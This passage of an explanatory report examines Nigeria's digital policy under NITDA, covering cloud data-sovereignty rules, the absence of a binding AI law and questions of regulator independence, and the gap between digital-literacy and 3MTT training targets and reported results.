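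The part awaiting approval would affect AI more directly. It sorts federal government data, and regulated data the government has designated as sovereign, into four levels. Classified data would have to stay on computers in Nigeria. Highly sensitive data, such as health and biometric records, would also have to be stored in Nigeria but could be processed in other approved environments. Routine records could use a mix of local and foreign hosting if NITDA agreed, and public information would have no restrictions. A ministry could therefore run health records through a chatbot hosted abroad only in an approved environment. The policy would not regulate the accuracy or fairness of the chatbot's answers.

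The relationship between these cloud documents is unclear. In the cloud computing guideline, NITDA (2026) lists a "National Sovereign Cloud Policy" as a related document, which may be an earlier name for the policy the government released two weeks later or a separate document. Templars says the new policy replaces the 2019 one but does not mention NITDA's mandatory policy of October 2025.

### The missing AI law

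Critics say Nigeria is promoting AI faster than it is regulating it. *Ambition without architecture* (Ochube, 2026) warned that the lack of binding AI legislation would cause escalating harm. In allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026), Adetokunbo Abiola wrote that hospitals use AI without a standard way of verifying it, and that nobody has to audit a bank's fraud-detection model against local fraud patterns before it goes live. He described a trader who was left without money for food or stock when her bank froze her account for two to three days because an AI system had misread her transactions. NITDA's code of practice for AI was still a draft.

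Nigeria already has a statutory right that covers some of these cases, so "void" is too strong a word. Section 37 of the Data Protection Act of 2023 protects people from significant decisions made solely by automated processing of their personal data, as Glory Chidera Madueke notes in *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (allAfrica, 2026). Where the law allows such decisions, people can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. But Madueke also cites the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's finding that many organisations ignore the requirement for human involvement, a practice it called "quite notorious in credit scoring". Enforcing the existing law might help the trader with the frozen account more than passing a new one.

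The bill would fill some of the gap, but slowly, because the 2025 text does not automatically require AI to be tested before release. NITDA would first have to write regulations, accredit auditors and decide which systems need an audit. The software guidelines come closer to what Abiola wants because they require testing before release. When he wrote, they were three months old but not yet in force, and they still lack tests designed for AI.

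### One regulator for everything?

In the Open Government Partnership commitments, NITDA acknowledges that Nigeria's digital frameworks are "fragmented and siloed", with duplicated effort and little openness about enforcement. It promises a national policy on the responsible use of AI and other technologies by the third quarter of 2026, and a group of officials, companies and civil society organisations to coordinate the work.

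The 2025 text of the bill would not create a single rulebook. AI companies would answer to both NITDA and the data protection commission, and NITDA would have to work with sector regulators on sandboxes. The software guidelines also let regulators in areas such as finance and health add their own requirements. IT Edge News.Africa, which supports the bill, nonetheless presents NITDA as a future "super-regulator" that would replace overlapping rules with a single national benchmark and so reassure startups and investors. A lead regulator could still help a startup that now has to ask several agencies which rules apply.

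A single regulator also raises the question of independence. IT Edge News.Africa treats NITDA's dual role of promoting and regulating technology as a strength. But Madueke notes that the National AI Strategy calls for an independent AI regulator, and she asks who would oversee the government's own use of AI. NITDA would not easily fill that role because it runs NCAIR, supports AI startups and uses AI in its own offices, and under the bill it would have to follow the minister's general policy directions.

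The ministry has already accepted the case for separating such roles in cloud computing. NITDA regulates cloud services, Galaxy Backbone runs them and a third agency oversees procurement, an arrangement meant to avoid conflicts of interest, according to allAfrica's *FG Unveils National Digital Cloud Policy, Targets $750m Investment in 24 Months* (2026). The bill's AI chapter has no such separation. Because public bodies count as "artificial intelligence agents", NITDA would have to follow the rules it enforces, and the chapter names no other body to investigate if NITDA broke them.

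## What does the plan promise on digital skills, and what has it delivered so far?

SRAP 2.0's first pillar covers digital literacy and technical talent. NITDA wants 70% of Nigerians to be digitally literate by 2027 and 95% by 2030. The ministry's 3MTT programme aims to train three million people by the end of 2027. According to Alao, Abdullahi said the programme should also connect trainees with jobs.

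In Tech Economy's *NITDA Takes Digital Transformation Agenda to the Grassroots* (2024), Abdullahi said President Tinubu added the 70% mid-term target. Only that target and the three million target are due within the plan's term.

### What counts as literate

NITDA's *National Digital Literacy Framework* (2023) defines digital literacy as the basic knowledge, skills and attitudes a person needs to use digital technologies competently, safely and appropriately. NITDA adapted it from DigComp, the European Commission's list of digital skills, which covers five areas: information, communication, content creation, safety and problem solving. NITDA added a sixth area from UNESCO, on operating devices and software, because most Nigerians go online by phone and most existing courses are designed for PC users.

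The six areas contain 23 skills, such as searching for information and protecting personal data, and there are eight levels of proficiency. At level 1, a person can do basic tasks with guidance. At level 3, they can solve straightforward problems alone. Levels 7 and 8 are for specialists.

NITDA did not set the pass mark needed to measure progress towards a percentage target. Far more Nigerians would count as digitally literate if level 1 were enough than if they had to reach level 3 in all six areas. The framework is also only "recommended", so schools and employers can ignore it.

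### Where Nigeria started

NITDA does not seem to have measured baseline digital literacy against its own framework. Its *DL4ALL Workshop Report* (2025), on a meeting of about 200 people in Abuja that April, puts national digital literacy at about 50% in several passages and 44% in another, and cites no source for either figure. Participants were still calling for a national index.

The 50% may come from a 2021 World Bank estimate that half of Nigerians had no digital skills. *Adopting a National Digital Literacy Framework & Assessment for Nigeria* (Muoneke, 2024), a consultant's paper for the bank, cites that estimate and a 2022 survey by the telecoms regulator, in which 68% of participants had moderate skills with smartphones but only 31% with desktop computers. The choice of device could therefore change the measured literacy rate by more than the 20 points NITDA hopes to gain.

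The government's 2020 broadband plan aimed for 60% digital literacy by 2025, but that year NITDA still put the level at 50% or below. This suggests that the roadmap's goal will be hard to reach.

Muoneke gives Nigeria's population as 219 million in 2022. At that size, raising digital literacy from 50% to 70% means making about 44 million more people literate, or about 57 million if the starting rate is 44%. NITDA's goal of training 50 million people by 2027 falls between the two, but it would be enough for the smaller increase only if nearly every trainee started below the literacy threshold and finished above it.

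### Schools and universities

The framework's timetable for education set December 2024 as the deadline for NITDA to develop curricula for every level and for the education ministry to make digital literacy a core subject. By December 2025, teachers were to be trained and certified, schools were to have the equipment they needed, and the national examination boards were to include the subject.

The curriculum work probably ran late. In April 2025 NITDA was still working with the national curriculum council to add digital literacy training. In November 2026 Abdullahi said the government was still integrating digital skills from kindergarten to university, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Early results include a course at Nasarawa State University that its vice-chancellor called the first on digital literacy at a Nigerian university.

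Teachers may be the bigger obstacle. Muoneke cites a finding by the federal basic education commission that more than 60% of public school teachers lacked digital literacy. Wolfenden (2025) reported in *DL4ALL* that NITDA had trained 3,600 teachers online by December 2025, when it began training in person. Some of those attending in Abuja were to become "master trainers" and teach thousands more in their states, so most of the teaching had yet to happen in the month of the deadline.

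Funding was also uncertain. NITDA had planned to sponsor a law by the end of 2024 to create a Digital Literacy Fund, but four months later the Abuja workshop was still recommending one.

### Digital Literacy for All

NITDA's main scheme for reaching the public is Digital Literacy for All (DL4ALL), which it launched in 2024. NITDA's *About DL4ALL* describes programmes for schools, the workforce and the informal sector, which includes market traders and artisans. Learners can study online, in workshops or from printed booklets, at foundational or intermediate level. NITDA wants to train 30 million people in the informal sector, 15 million in education and 5 million in formal work, a total of 50 million.

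Training for the informal sector depends on members of the National Youth Service Corps. Godfrey (2025) reported that NITDA wanted 460 "digital champions" a year in each of the 36 states and the capital territory, with each champion training 600 people. That would mean 17,020 champions and about 10.2 million trainees a year, or roughly 30 million trainees in three years.

By October 2026 the champions programme had more than 20,000 trainers and over 803,000 trainees. NITDA had found plenty of champions, but they had trained an average of about 40 people each, not 600. Unless the records omit many trainees, the programme had reached less than 3% of its target of 30 million.

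Every federal civil servant had to finish an online course within two months, and a dashboard ranked ministries by their progress, according to Technology Times. Godfrey put enrolment at more than 30,000 in November 2025. NITDA also wants government jobs to require a digital literacy certificate.

### What the national count shows

On 20 October 2026, NITDA unveiled a national dashboard showing about 2.76 million "training achievements" from public bodies, companies and charities. The total had been about 707,000 at the start of the year, according to *Nigeria records 2.7m digital literacy beneficiaries* (Nnamani, 2026).

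Lailah Sanusi, research lead at Digitalcore Nigeria, asked the workshop whether the rise came from more training or more reporting. She said 244 organisations had approval to use the dashboard but only 44 had submitted data. Abdullahi said 248 had reported, but that figure may count registrations. If Sanusi is right, the dashboard could be missing a lot of training. It could also count some people more than once, since one person can complete several courses.

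Of the trainees counted, about a third were women, 0.62% had disabilities, and three-quarters were under 35.

EconoTimes' *Nigeria Records 2.76 Million Digital Training Achievements as Tracker Debuts* (2026) also reports that the count starts in January 2022, two years before SRAP 2.0's official term, and that the dashboard listed 1,277,029 people as "verified digitally literate" five days before the launch. That is the closest thing to a literacy figure, but it is under 1% of the population and leaves out everyone who learned without a recorded course. It isn't clear what NITDA or its partners did to verify people's skills.

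Older totals do not help to show a trend. In August 2023, Disu (2023), in *NITDA empowers over 3 million Nigerians with digital skills*, credited the agency with reaching more people than the dashboard showed three years later for all the organisations reporting to it, so the two totals must measure different things.

Abdullahi acknowledged at the launch that counting trainees was not the ultimate measure of digital literacy, and said NITDA should look at whether people can use what they learned. At that time, Nigeria had no published digital literacy rate to compare with the 70% target.

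### Three million technical workers

3MTT is for people who want technical careers. By May 2024 it had finished a pilot phase and trained over 30,000 people. The latest figures come from YNaija's *Federal Ministry Opens 3MTT Delivery Network, with N4 Billion in Partner Funding* (2026).

| Stage | Total by November 2026 | Share of the three million goal |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | More than 1.8 million | 60% |
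| Trained | 179,000 | 6% |
| Certified | No figure given | Unknown |
| In work after training | No figure given | Unknown |

The ministry says more than 300,000 people have benefited, including those who used 3MTT's wider community resources. Even this broader count is only about 10% of the three million people the programme aims to train by the end of 2027. To reach that target, it would have to train more than 200,000 people a month, which is more than it trained in its first three years combined. It will almost certainly miss the target unless the ministry changes what counts as training.

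Demand for training is high, with about ten people registered for every one trained. The ministry is now trying to fix the link between training and jobs. For the fifth group of trainees, employers and training organisations can apply for funding if they show evidence of real vacancies. They help choose the trainees, and the ministry pays them based on verified results. Other organisations can join without funding and use 3MTT's systems and shared standards.

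Partners including the European Union, Denmark and the MacArthur Foundation are paying for the fifth group. The ministry has about ₦4 billion for the fifth and sixth groups together. That would be about ₦1,400, or roughly a dollar, for each of the 2.8 million people still to train, so it can pay for only a small part of the goal. Applications for the fifth group's funding closed on 30 November 2026, and the first evidence on whether this approach leads to jobs will probably come in 2027.

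### AI courses

AI has a small place in the skills programmes. The literacy framework lists 23 skills, including programming, but none is named for AI. According to ITPulse, Abdullahi said civil servants who finished the basic course would move on from 2026 to subjects such as cybersecurity, data, programming and AI. NITDA provides the training with the Cisco Networking Academy, run by the American network equipment company.

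3MTT's total of 179,000 includes participants in a "DeepTech" programme, but the ministry did not say in its November statement how many people took it or how many studied AI. Neither scheme therefore has a count to compare with the National AI Strategy's target of AI skills for 70% of young workers.

### The 2026 review

NITDA assessed its own progress on the first plan and said it had achieved more than 80% of 70 initiatives, or at least 57. The initiatives ranged from industry meetings to training artisans, so "achieved" could mean very different things. An agency could also reach that percentage by finishing most of the easy initiatives without completing the most useful ones.

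Abdullahi now says NITDA should not grade itself, because an agency that does so can give itself any score it wants. At a workshop in Abuja on 11 November 2026, he said Lagos Business School would help review SRAP 2.0 and develop its successor, THISDAY reported. He also asked stakeholders there whether NITDA had kept its promises and what they wanted from the next plan.

Raymond Onuoha of the business school presented the main results of the past three years. He said the next step was to move from activity to outcomes, with stakeholders' help. The table lists each of his figures alongside a possible outcome.

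| Reported result | Possible measure of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 2.8 million people certified in digital skills | How many can do set tasks unaided, or found work |
| Over 700 startups supported | How many are still trading, and how many people they employ |
| $51.2 million mobilised for startups, plus another $100 million | What the firms achieved with the money |
| 17 regulatory standards and frameworks | How many organisations comply, and whether services improved |
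| Nearly 80,000 people trained in cybersecurity | Whether their employers suffer fewer successful attacks |
| ₦2.77 trillion of public IT projects reviewed, ₦141 billion saved | Final costs, and whether the systems work |

Some of these results are hard to interpret even as measures of activity. As THISDAY reported him, Onuoha did not say who provided the startup money or whether it was grants, loans or investment. The 17 frameworks include the 2026 cloud investment strategy, which sets no rules. The 80,000 cybersecurity trainees may also be counted in the 2.8 million.

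### What 2.8 million means

3MTT's own count is 179,000 people. Counting all 2.8 million towards the programme would put it 93% of the way to its goal, but that figure probably comes from the literacy dashboard, which had reached 2.76 million three weeks earlier. If so, it covers nearly five years, not three, and mixes short courses in basic skills with more advanced training. "Certified" would also be too strong, since the dashboard listed fewer than half that number as verified.

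The 2.8 million figure is under 6% of DL4ALL's goal of 50 million. NITDA can therefore appear to have almost succeeded or barely begun, depending on which target is used. None of these percentages measures how many Nigerians are digitally literate or how many trainees found jobs, which is what the pillar promised.

Testing trainees before and after a course would help with the first question, and participants at the 2025 workshop recommended it. For the second, the ministry would need to follow 3MTT's trainees into work and ideally compare them with similar applicants who did not get a place. It could draw that comparison group from the more than 1.6 million people who registered but have not been trained.

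### The savings from IT project clearance

NITDA reviews public bodies' technology projects through a process called IT project clearance. This can save money by stopping a ministry from buying a system that another ministry already has, or by lowering an inflated price. The reported savings of ₦141 billion are about 5% of the ₦2.77 trillion worth of projects that NITDA reviewed.

A profile of Abdullahi on a conference website run by JICA, Japan's development agency, gives a much larger figure of over ₦312 billion. The profile is undated and doesn't say what period the figure covers, but it attributes the savings to his leadership, which began before SRAP 2.0. Both totals could be right if clearance saved at least ₦171 billion before the three years that Onuoha covered. They could also be based on different methods, so the lower figure does not show that savings fell.

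Neither source explains how NITDA calculates a saving. A lower price at approval saves nothing if the project later runs over budget, so an auditor would need the proposed price, the approved price and the final bill for each project.

### How independent is the review?

The review is more independent than NITDA's grading of the first plan, but NITDA chose the reviewer, a school it had already engaged to study its mandate and strategy and to write Nigerian case studies for staff training. A member of the school also moderated a panel at NITDA's 2025 literacy workshop. The school will help write the next plan too, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

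The figures probably came from NITDA's records, and THISDAY's report does not mention any separate checks. Some stakeholders may hesitate to criticise an agency that funds them or approves their projects. But the review was still under way in November 2026, and Onuoha was already pressing for outcomes and international comparisons, so the finished assessment could be more critical than the presentation.

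THISDAY's report on the presentation included nothing about AI research. It gave no count of papers or world ranking and did not mention the six university centres, although NITDA had set targets for all three.
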